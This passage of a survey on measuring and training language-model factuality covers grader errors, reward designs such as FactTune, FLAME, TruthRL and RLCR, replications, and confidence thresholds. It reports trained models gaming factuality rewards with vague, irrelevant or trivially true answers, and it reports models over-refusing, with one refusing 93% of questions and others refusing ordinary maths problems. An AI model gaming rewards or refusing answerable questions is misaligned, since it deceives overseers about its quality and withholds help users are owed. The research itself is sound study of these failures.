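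Niwa and colleagues collected 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Only 25% of the claims answered the question directly. All six models they tested as graders were less accurate on these claims than on supplementary ones, though the gap was statistically significant for only three. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, was 67% accurate on direct answers and 77% on supplementary claims. Irrelevant claims can also inflate a score. Amatya and colleagues found that filtering them out lowered precision by 4–15 points.

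True claims can also mislead when they appear together. Suppose a biography says that an accountant left a firm in March and that police searched the firm in April. A reader will probably suspect the accountant, who may have left to go back to university. Each claim passes, so the answer scores 1.0. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that splitting a text may preserve what is true in it but lose what it implies. Tests of graders also miss this if the people who provide the reference labels judge one claim at a time.

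### Errors of the grading model

Even with the right source page, graders make many mistakes. In the test by Niwa and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 labelled about 74–75% of claims correctly when given the page that settled the claim. In *ElementCheck* (2026), graders' accuracy, averaged across labels, was 71–75% with two possible labels and 53–58% with three.

The text around a claim can also influence the grader. Niwa and colleagues told the grading models to judge only the claim and use the rest of the answer only to work out what the claim referred to. One of the smaller open models labelled 54% of claims as supported when it saw only the claim and the evidence, and 93% when it also saw the question and the full answer. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 were much less affected.

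Two graders with similar accuracy may flag different claims. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compared two graders with balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%. In five of 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged.

A grader's total can be accurate even when many of its individual labels are wrong. If 60 of 100 claims are true, a grader that rejects 12 true claims and accepts 12 false ones still reports a precision of 60%, with 24 labels wrong. FActScore's published error rate of under 2% is the difference between the automatic and human totals, not the share of wrong labels. That rate also depends on choosing the best version of the grader for each model being scored. The version that gave ChatGPT 58.7%, close to the human score of 58.3%, gave the search assistant Perplexity 61.6%, compared with a human score of 71.5%.

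Whether scores are too high or too low depends on the subject. Two members of Amatya's team checked 300 claims from biographies and general questions. Among the claims on which the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Scores on such questions are therefore probably too low, while the medical results suggest that scores in medicine are too high. A constant bias does little harm to comparisons between models, but it matters more in training because it allows reward hacking.

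## Fine-tuning models on factuality scores

Once a program can score answers for accuracy, developers can train a model to write answers that score higher. Fine-tuning on accurate answers from experts, or from a model with a search engine, is simpler but can make the model less accurate, because it teaches the model to state facts it hasn't learned. Most factuality training therefore uses the model's own answers, and the methods differ mainly in what they reward.

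### Training on facts the model does not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first worked out which facts a model already knew. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of four worked examples, and for each set recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. A fact counted as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

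The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown facts did almost no harm. With longer training the model learned them too, and its accuracy fell. A simple formula fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

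where *k* and *u* are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half of the set is unknown, the formula gives about 40.5% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned everything.

After long training on only unknown facts, the model correctly answered just 55.8% of the test questions it had reliably answered correctly before. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoids most of this loss. The model scored higher after training on facts it had sometimes got right (43.6%) than after training on facts it had always got right (40.5%), so keeping only the best-known facts isn't the best approach either.

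Part of the harm may be forgetting. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly eroded what it had learned about others in pretraining, while it learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing old facts into the new data only partly prevented the forgetting.

Fine-tuning also seems to teach a model how to respond to unfamiliar questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that a fine-tuned model, when asked about unfamiliar facts, imitates the answers its training data gave for other unfamiliar facts. If those answers were confident and specific, the model's made-up answers will be too. Kang and colleagues, whose work Lin and colleagues summarise in *FLAME*, conclude that developers should teach models to abstain or give less detail on unfamiliar questions.

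Gekhman and colleagues studied short answers from one model. Lin and colleagues found the same problem in whole biographies, in a pilot experiment with Llama-2 7B. Giving the model retrieved documents made its biographies much more accurate, but fine-tuning it on those biographies made the model less accurate. The scores are FActScore precision, in percent.

| How the model wrote its biographies | Precision | False claims per biography |
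|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 39.1 | 22.0 |
| Before fine-tuning, with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| Trained to prefer its own more accurate biographies | 41.6 | 20.7 |
| Trained to prefer biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5 | 34.9 |

In the last row, every preferred example contained details the model could not have produced from memory. The model learned to write with that level of detail without learning the facts.

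### Ranking a model's own answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had introduced the method behind the most accurate of the fine-tuned models in that table. The method, FactTune, has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, such as ten biographies of the same person.
2. A program splits each answer into claims and scores the answer.
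3. The program compares every pair of answers to the same prompt and labels the higher-scoring one as better. Ten biographies give up to 45 pairs.
4. Preference optimisation makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The last step uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts the model to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

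Here *y*_w is the better answer and *y*_l the worse one, π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before the training, and σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the better answer and halved that of the worse one. With β = 1, the expression inside σ is ln 4, and σ gives 80%. As training moves the probabilities of the two answers further apart in this direction, the result gets closer to 100% and the model has less left to learn from the pair.

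Tian and colleagues scored answers in two ways. The first was FActScore, with Wikipedia as evidence. The second used no outside evidence, but turned each claim into a question, asked the model that question 20 times, and measured how consistent the answers were. If the model gives 1955 as Yo-Yo Ma's year of birth 14 times and 1953 six times, the claim scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. This method cannot detect errors that the model repeats every time.

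Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on factuality scores that used Wikipedia as evidence, then compared it with Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own assistant version of the model. They report that the fine-tuned model's error rate was 53% lower for biographies and 50% lower for medical questions. However, on average 88.0% of the claims in its biographies were correct, against 77.4% for Llama-2-Chat, which implies a reduction closer to 47%. Its biographies averaged 19.3 correct facts, against 21.4 for Llama-2-Chat, and its medical answers had more than Llama-2-Chat's.

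Those figures compare a model trained for these two tasks with a general assistant. When Tian and colleagues applied the same training to Llama-2-Chat, the share of correct claims rose from 77.4% to 82.1% for biographies and from 61.9% to 66.7% for medical questions, which cut the error rates by about 21% and 13%. Training on one task also helped a little on the other, so the model had learned more than facts about particular people. But FActScore supplied both the training signal and the final measurement, so a flaw in the score would inflate both. The training also made the writing less fluent. GPT-4 rated the Wikipedia-trained model more fluent than an ordinary fine-tuned one in only 33 of 100 comparisons.

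### Changing the supervised stage as well

FactTune starts after supervised fine-tuning, when the model may already have learned to make claims beyond what it knows. FLAME, the method that Lin and colleagues built on their pilot, changes both supervised fine-tuning and the stage that follows. The model first sorts instructions into those that call for facts ("Please give me a brief history of coffee") and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. Supervised fine-tuning then replaces the human answers only for the factual instructions. The new answers come from the pretrained model, which is given five similar instructions with human answers as examples.

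In the preference stage, FLAME uses two sets of answer pairs. One set ranks answers by how well they follow the instruction. For the other, Lin and colleagues take four answers to a factual instruction and pair the answer that has the highest factual precision with the one that has the lowest. They discard a factual pair if its two answers differ much in how well they follow the instruction, so that the model doesn't learn to give up helpfulness for accuracy.

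FLAME raised the precision of Llama-2 70B's biographies to 47.9%, from 42.3% with standard training. Helpfulness did not suffer, as a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to the standard model's 51.2% of the time on general instructions. Changing only the supervised stage, so that the model no longer trained on unfamiliar facts, gave a precision of 46.3%, while changing only the preference stage gave 44.9%. The supervised change therefore accounted for more of the gain.

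Rewarding accuracy alone worked less well. A model trained only on the factual pairs scored 47.1% for accuracy but won only 40.8% of comparisons with the standard model. No version did as well as the pretrained model, which scored 53.1% on biographies when given five examples in its prompt. FLAME recovered some of the accuracy lost in turning a pretrained model into an assistant, though for little-known people it did so partly by writing less.

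### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

DPO in this form uses a fixed set of answers, which stops resembling what the model writes as training changes it. Reinforcement learning scores fresh answers throughout, but checking them has to be fast. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer until Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran its steps in parallel and brought this below five seconds. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason at length before answering, with the reward

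$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda \ln(1+S) + \mu\,w$$

where *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *S* the number with support. The term *w* is 1 if another model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The second term is included because precision alone can give higher scores to answers with few claims. Suppose one answer makes three claims, all supported, and another makes 12, of which nine are supported. The first term gives the short answer 3/4 = 0.75 and the long one 9/13 ≈ 0.69. With λ = 0.1, the second term adds 0.14 to the short answer and 0.23 to the long one, so the long answer now scores higher, at 0.92 against 0.89.

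The third term guards against a different trick, which is to give answers that are precise and detailed but mostly useless. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried several combinations of weights. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

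| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained their main model for precision and relevance, with no weight on detail. It gained 23.1 points of precision and made 23% more supported claims than the untrained model. They describe answers with too little detail as a danger they met in their experiments, but in these runs even the reward for precision alone produced more supported claims. One reason may be the 1 added to the denominator of the precision term. Three supported claims out of three earn 0.75, while 30 out of 30 earn 0.97,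 so this term already favours longer answers when precision is equal. Relevance suffered, and more weight on detail made this worse. The model trained for precision and detail, without relevance, has the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate.

A model trained with DPO reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main model, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The DPO pairs did not account for relevance, so the fairer comparison is with reinforcement learning for precision only, which had a win rate of 43.5%. Scoring fresh answers seems to help somewhat, and the relevance term helps more. No people checked the answers in the final evaluation, but it used a different version of VeriScore and a stronger judge than training did, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the quirks of one grader.

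### All or nothing

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) replaced the count of claims with a single score for the whole answer. A verifier model compares the answer with retrieved web pages and gives it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Because the answer doesn't have to be split into claims, training ran two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

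On its own, this rule heavily penalizes detail. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims is free of errors 77% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. An answer with no claims always earns the full reward. A penalty for moving away from the starting model counteracts this. When the penalty was weak, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers. A stronger penalty made it easiest to gain reward by leaving out doubtful claims and keeping the rest.

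With the chosen settings, the share of unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). On short questions, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, mostly because the model began to say "I don't know".

A VeriScore reward reduced unsupported claims in long answers almost as much, to 40.6%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The all-or-nothing reward left that score at 53.9. The VeriScore model tended to write general statements that were trivially true. As Chen, Asai and colleagues describe it, this comparison used VeriScore alone, without the relevance term that protected the win rate in the work by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, so it does not show that an all-or-nothing reward beats the best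 graded one. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if any of ten general benchmarks fell by more than 10%, then reported results on the same benchmarks, which makes the preserved skills a little less impressive.

Checking only for contradictions can miss invented details about obscure people, because web pages seldom contradict such details. The trained models still did well when evaluated on whether evidence supported each claim. Checking for contradictions does not fully explain this success, because when the reward was the percentage of claims without a contradiction, the model padded its answers with less relevant facts. Simply turning VeriScore into a pass or fail score with a 50% threshold did not preserve helpfulness.

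### Reinforcement learning that ignores the facts along the way

Much reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only a correct final answer, typically in mathematics or programming. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) argue that this makes models hallucinate more. They compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on three tests of truthfulness. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on all three. For example, it scored 51.8% at telling a correct answer from a false one, while V3 scored 70.6%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found the same for long answers, where R1's precision was 44.7% and V3's was 55.0%.

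Li and Ng explain this through the learning signal. If a sampled answer is right with probability *p* and only right answers earn a reward, then the variance of the signal, relative to the square of its average, is

$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

This value is 1 when *p* is 50% and 99 when *p* is 1%, so on hard questions the model learns from rare, large updates. A model that always gives the same wrong answer receives no reward to learn from and does not change. Training must also keep the model's answers varied enough to find the right ones, which according to Li and Ng raises the risk of false statements. The argument explains why errors survive training better than it explains why a model would start making new ones.

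The evidence also doesn't fully support the conclusion. It compares finished models instead of following one model through training. In four of the six pairs, the reasoning model was fine-tuned on solutions written by R1 and had no reinforcement learning of its own. Fine-tuning on another model's text can do harm for the reasons Gekhman and colleagues found. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, also did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. Some reasoning models clearly hallucinate more, but the cause is not settled.

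As a remedy, Li and Ng propose checking the reasoning as well as the answer. Their method, FSPO, compares each sentence of the reasoning with supplied evidence and scores it 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. It adds the average of these scores to the reward for the final answer. FSPO then adjusts the training signal for each sentence, so that the model becomes more likely to produce a supported sentence even if the answer was bad, and less likely to produce a contradicted one even if the answer was good.

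They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions with Wikipedia evidence and 8,000 mathematics problems. Its truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. It also did better than a model trained on the same questions but rewarded only for its final answers. Reinforcement learning for reasoning can therefore coincide with fewer hallucinations, at least where someone can supply the evidence.

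### Five methods rebuilt

Each method's developers measured these gains using their own models, data and scores. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to rebuild five of the methods, and none reproduced in full. The five were FLAME and the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, plus three others called FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH. The study did not include FactTune or the all-or-nothing reward.

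When rebuilt at its original size, FLAME beat standard training by 2.6 points on the factuality of biographies, about half the published gain. But the judge preferred its answers only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. The original reward models were not available, and the substitutes may explain part of the difference.

FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable instead of ranking pairs. The model its developers released made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the model it started from. A model that Amatya and colleagues trained themselves got worse, but they had left out the general-purpose data that the original recipe mixes in. The developers' own test without that data also showed a slight loss.

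KnowRL shows how a score can rise while a model becomes less useful. Its training gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, plus a factuality score for the reasoning. On a test of 500 short questions, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 2.0% before training to 5.7% in the released model, in line with the published result. But the released model refused 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and answered only two correctly, down from nine.

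Amatya and colleagues trained a model with a rebuilt version of the reward by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, while the number of supported claims fell. They had predicted a small gain because they trained for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, so the result is weak evidence of what the full training would do.

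They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and tested the resulting models in the same way. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA are sets of short questions.

| Method | TruthfulQA, correct (%) | SimpleQA, declined (%) | Claims per biography | Biography precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 41.6 | 81.2 | 27.6 | 35.1 |
| FLAME | 42.4 | 85.1 | 23.5 | 33.8 |
| FactAlign | 43.5 | 81.3 | 27.1 | 34.3 |
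| KnowRL | 40.3 | 82.2 | 29.8 | 28.1 |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | 23.1 | 41.4 | 25.4 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 17.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 37.4 |

No method was significantly better overall than the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies only because its answers were about three words long. The only other significant gain came from the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which raised the combined score for precision and recall on biographies by 0.017 once irrelevant claims were removed. That gain disappeared when Amatya and colleagues changed the target number of claims from 20 to 23.

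### What went wrong, and how much the test can show

Amatya and colleagues blame the rewards, which in their view favour length, format or brevity over relevant facts. Their clearest example is an answer about the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model wrote that it had no information about Suarez, then described what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93. A relevant biography with 15 supported claims out of 29 would get 0.5, plus at most 0.1 for relevance. The model that produced the Suarez answer was trained without the relevance term, but adding the term made no measurable difference in such a short run.

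The rewards also rank answers differently. When Amatya and colleagues scored every method's answers with every method's reward, the untrained model's answers scored higher than FLAME's under FLAME's own reward.

The evidence that models learned to exploit the rewards is weaker. The reward used by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues can be raised by adding claims that are supported but irrelevant. Such claims appeared in 36% of that method's biographies, the lowest share among the methods that gave long answers, where the highest was 46%. The two large losses on TruthfulQA were already present after the supervised stage, before the model had received any reward. FAITH's biographies also shrank from 274 words to three in that stage, because its training examples were one-line answers to quiz questions.

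For every method, the later stage of training changed accuracy on short questions by less than one percentage point and precision on long ones by less than three. Factuality rewards may do little, or these runs may have been too short to show an effect. The common test used smaller training budgets than the original papers and trained only adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a model while the rest of it stays fixed. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, so they cannot say how much the results would vary by chance.

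FLAME was also at a disadvantage in the common test. Its supervised stage depends on the model learning from its own answers, but Amatya and colleagues reused answers that Llama-2 70B had written for the earlier rebuild. The 8B model therefore learned facts from another model, which FLAME is designed to avoid.

The choice of evidence also affects the outcome. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, FLAME and the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues scored above the untrained model rather than slightly below it, and the difference was significant for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The study is good evidence that the published gains do not carry over easily to another model, a smaller budget and another score, but it does not refute the gains that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured after full training.

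### Rubrics and estimates of what the model knows

A reward that counts true claims does not measure whether they are the ones the reader needs. Rubric rewards are meant to fix this by listing, for each question, the points a good answer should make. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an early version, which prepares a checklist of facts for every question before training and combines the factual reward with a general quality score, a format check and a length penalty. Under such a reward, general remarks about garden designers would not raise the checklist score, and leaving out the gardens that Suarez designed would lower it.

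A rubric would also measure losses that the all-or-nothing rule ignores, such as the drop in coverage that Wang, Yang and colleagues found when they rewarded only answers with no unsupported sentences. A rubric's weak point is its list, because the model earns nothing for a true and useful fact that the list omits and learns any error that the list contains.

Training can push a model to answer beyond its knowledge, a problem that Gekhman and colleagues identified and that calibration-aware methods address. FAITH, published in 2026, has the model answer each training question several times and uses the consistency of the answers to estimate whether the model knows the fact. It adds this estimate to the prompt and uses it to adjust the reward, so that the model can learn to answer when it knows the fact and refuse when it doesn't.

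In the rebuild by Amatya and colleagues, the estimates were informative, since the model was more than twice as accurate on questions marked as known as on those marked as unknown. But the model made almost no use of them. The estimates marked between 17% and 56% of the questions in the four test sets as unknown, and the model refused almost none. Reinforcement learning raised precision on questions marked as known by 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 in the original paper. The full published system gained about ten points, but it includes a final step, omitted from the rebuild, that corrects answers with retrieved documents. Most of that gain therefore seems to come from retrieval rather than from training the model to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't.

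## Training models to admit ignorance and state their confidence

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess, abstain by saying "I don't know", or answer and state how likely it is to be right. Reinforcement learning teaches it to do whichever earns the most reward. Several groups have therefore changed the scoring so that blind guessing is no longer a good strategy. They build on an analysis by Kalai and colleagues of why models guess.

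### Why pretraining leaves errors on rare facts

Kalai and colleagues begin with a task that is easier than writing true statements, which is recognising them. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones. A language model can sort the mixture by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If it sorts badly, it must also write many false statements. Leaving out some correction terms, the paper proves that

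$$\text{share of false statements written} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{share of statements sorted wrongly}$$

If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a program can only guess whether a given date is right. It will misjudge half of the dates it is shown, and nearly all the dates it writes for such people will be false.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday has not appeared. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proven bound is somewhat lower, mainly because it subtracts 12 percentage points for a million training statements, or 1.5 points for a hundred million.

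The result holds only for calibrated models, which pretraining tends to produce. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates, but it would be useless at predicting text. Later training can make a model more cautious in this way, so hallucination isn't inevitable in a finished assistant.

Models also make errors that don't involve rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

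### The confidence threshold

Later training often fails to teach caution, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give credit for right answers and score both wrong answers and abstentions as zero, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than an abstention.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t* and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*t*/(1−*t*) for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

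$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Answering raises a model's expected score only if its probability of being right, *p*, is greater than the threshold *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. A threshold of zero gives the usual right-or-wrong grading, and with a threshold of 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points.

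Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the threshold in every question and to add it to the benchmarks developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence beside them. If the penalty is hidden, models that guess more score best when it is light but fall behind more cautious models when it is heavy. A model that is given the threshold can adapt and do well at any level.

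### Objections to this account

Kalai and colleagues prove that tests that grade answers only as right or wrong reward guessing. They don't show that these tests cause hallucinations in finished assistants, which developers train with their own rewards. Developers who choose training methods by benchmark results would still pass the incentive on to their models, but the paper contains no experiment in which only the grading changes. Later studies of training include such experiments.

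The rule also depends on the model's estimate of *p*. If that estimate is high for a false answer, the model will still answer, so a penalty would leave many of the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories for grading answers. "Some time in autumn" is a better answer to the question about Adam Kalai's birthday than "I don't know", and some mistakes do far more harm than others. Their framework also counts a whole biography as an error if it contains one false claim. They argue that access to a search engine would not eliminate the problem, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

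### Teaching refusals by example

An older approach changes the training examples instead of the reward. In R-Tuning (Zhang and colleagues, 2024), developers identify the questions a model gets wrong and fine-tune it to express uncertainty about them. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this that sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know".

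Training a model to admit ignorance risks teaching it to refuse in general rather than to notice what it doesn't know. One model solved 83.0% of a set of grade-school maths problems before R-Tuning on factual questions. Afterwards, it refused 91.3% of the same problems and solved 2.4%, even though the training had included no arithmetic.

### A reward with three values

Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is better than abstaining only when *p* is above 50%. This is the threshold rule with *t* = 0.5.

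Training compares each response's reward with the average for the same question, as in Kenton and colleagues' work. Suppose a group of eight responses contains two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention. The average reward is −0.375, so the abstention's reward of 0 is above average and abstaining becomes more likely. With five right answers and two wrong ones, the average is +0.375 and abstaining becomes less likely. If the reward were 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, an abstention would never score above average. Abstaining would become less likely whenever the group contained a right answer, and no more likely in other groups.

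Wei and colleagues trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, which had retrieved documents to read, as percentages of questions averaged over all four sets.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the right answers | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
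| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-way reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Only the reward differs between the last two rows, so they come close to the experiment missing from the paper by Kalai and colleagues. Right-or-wrong scoring almost eliminated abstention. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half, but it also lowered right answers by about eight points compared with right-or-wrong scoring. The model therefore learned to abstain on some questions it could have got right.

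*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes preliminary runs in which three models trained with a penalty for mistakes all did better than copies trained with a right-or-wrong reward. The test itself penalised mistakes, so it is unsurprising that they did better.

TruthRL taught the model to be selective about when to abstain. On the maths problems where R-Tuning had badly hurt performance, the TruthRL model solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%. On factual questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time. It was worse at deciding when to abstain on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. Without retrieved documents, the TruthRL-trained Llama model got 8.2% of these right and 16.0% wrong, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on all of them.

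Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining, but this depends on how they measure success. If abstaining earns *r* points, answering has a higher expected score only when the probability of being right, *p*, exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. A reward of 0.5 therefore sets the threshold at 75%, the same as a penalty of 3 in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. Wei and colleagues compared the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the score that training with *r* = 0 optimizes. By that measure, the model trained with *r* = 0 got 37.2 and the one trained with *r* = 0.5 got 34.7. If each abstention counts as half a point, the *r* = 0.5 model does better, with 51.6 against 49.2.

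### What happens when abstaining pays more

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied this reward for two small models, Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen (4 billion). The models answered multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Granite | Qwen |
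|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At the highest reward, Granite refused every question, an even more complete collapse than KnowRL's. The break-even points suggest why. A model that cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones scores best by answering every question when its overall accuracy is above the break-even chance, and none when it is below. Before training, Granite was right on 46.8% of the questions, which is below the break-even chance in the last two rows, while Qwen was right on 67.5%, which is above it in all four. Granite could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, since 71% of the few answers it gave at a reward of zero were right. The test used only about 100 questions, so differences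 of a few points mean little.

On open-ended mathematics problems, the reward alone had no effect on abstention. Granite said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases before training, and reinforcement learning cannot reward a response that the model almost never produces. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it was right on 35% of the problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. A model trained without this fine-tuning was right on 66% and wrong on 34%. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different abstention rewards, but the added abstentions seem to have replaced far more right answers than wrong ones.

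### Rewarding honest confidence

An abstention reward builds one confidence threshold into the model. If the model instead states a probability with each answer, a doctor can ignore answers below 95% and a quiz player can accept any above 30%. This only works if the stated probabilities match how often the answers are correct.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with the Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome that Rahman and colleagues used for judges of debates. If the model states confidence *q*, and *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward in their method, RLCR, is

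$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

Suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being right. With probability *p* the reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)², and otherwise it is −*q*². The average is

$$2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only if *q* = *p*, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, while claiming certainty gives 0.40. Stating the true chance gives an average reward of *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

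The point for a right answer is necessary because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some other scoring rules would reward this trick even with the point. The logarithmic score, for example, adds ln *q* when the answer is right and ln(1 − *q*) when it is wrong. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would then score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score zero.

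Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. They measured *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If answers given with 80% confidence are right 60% of the time, the gap is 0.2. After training with a right-or-wrong reward, the error was 0.37. With RLCR it was 0.03, and accuracy was nearly the same (62.1%, against 63.0% with the right-or-wrong reward).

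Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model not to write out its reasoning about uncertainty, its error rose only to 0.09. When they asked the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to write out such reasoning, its error fell only to 0.34.

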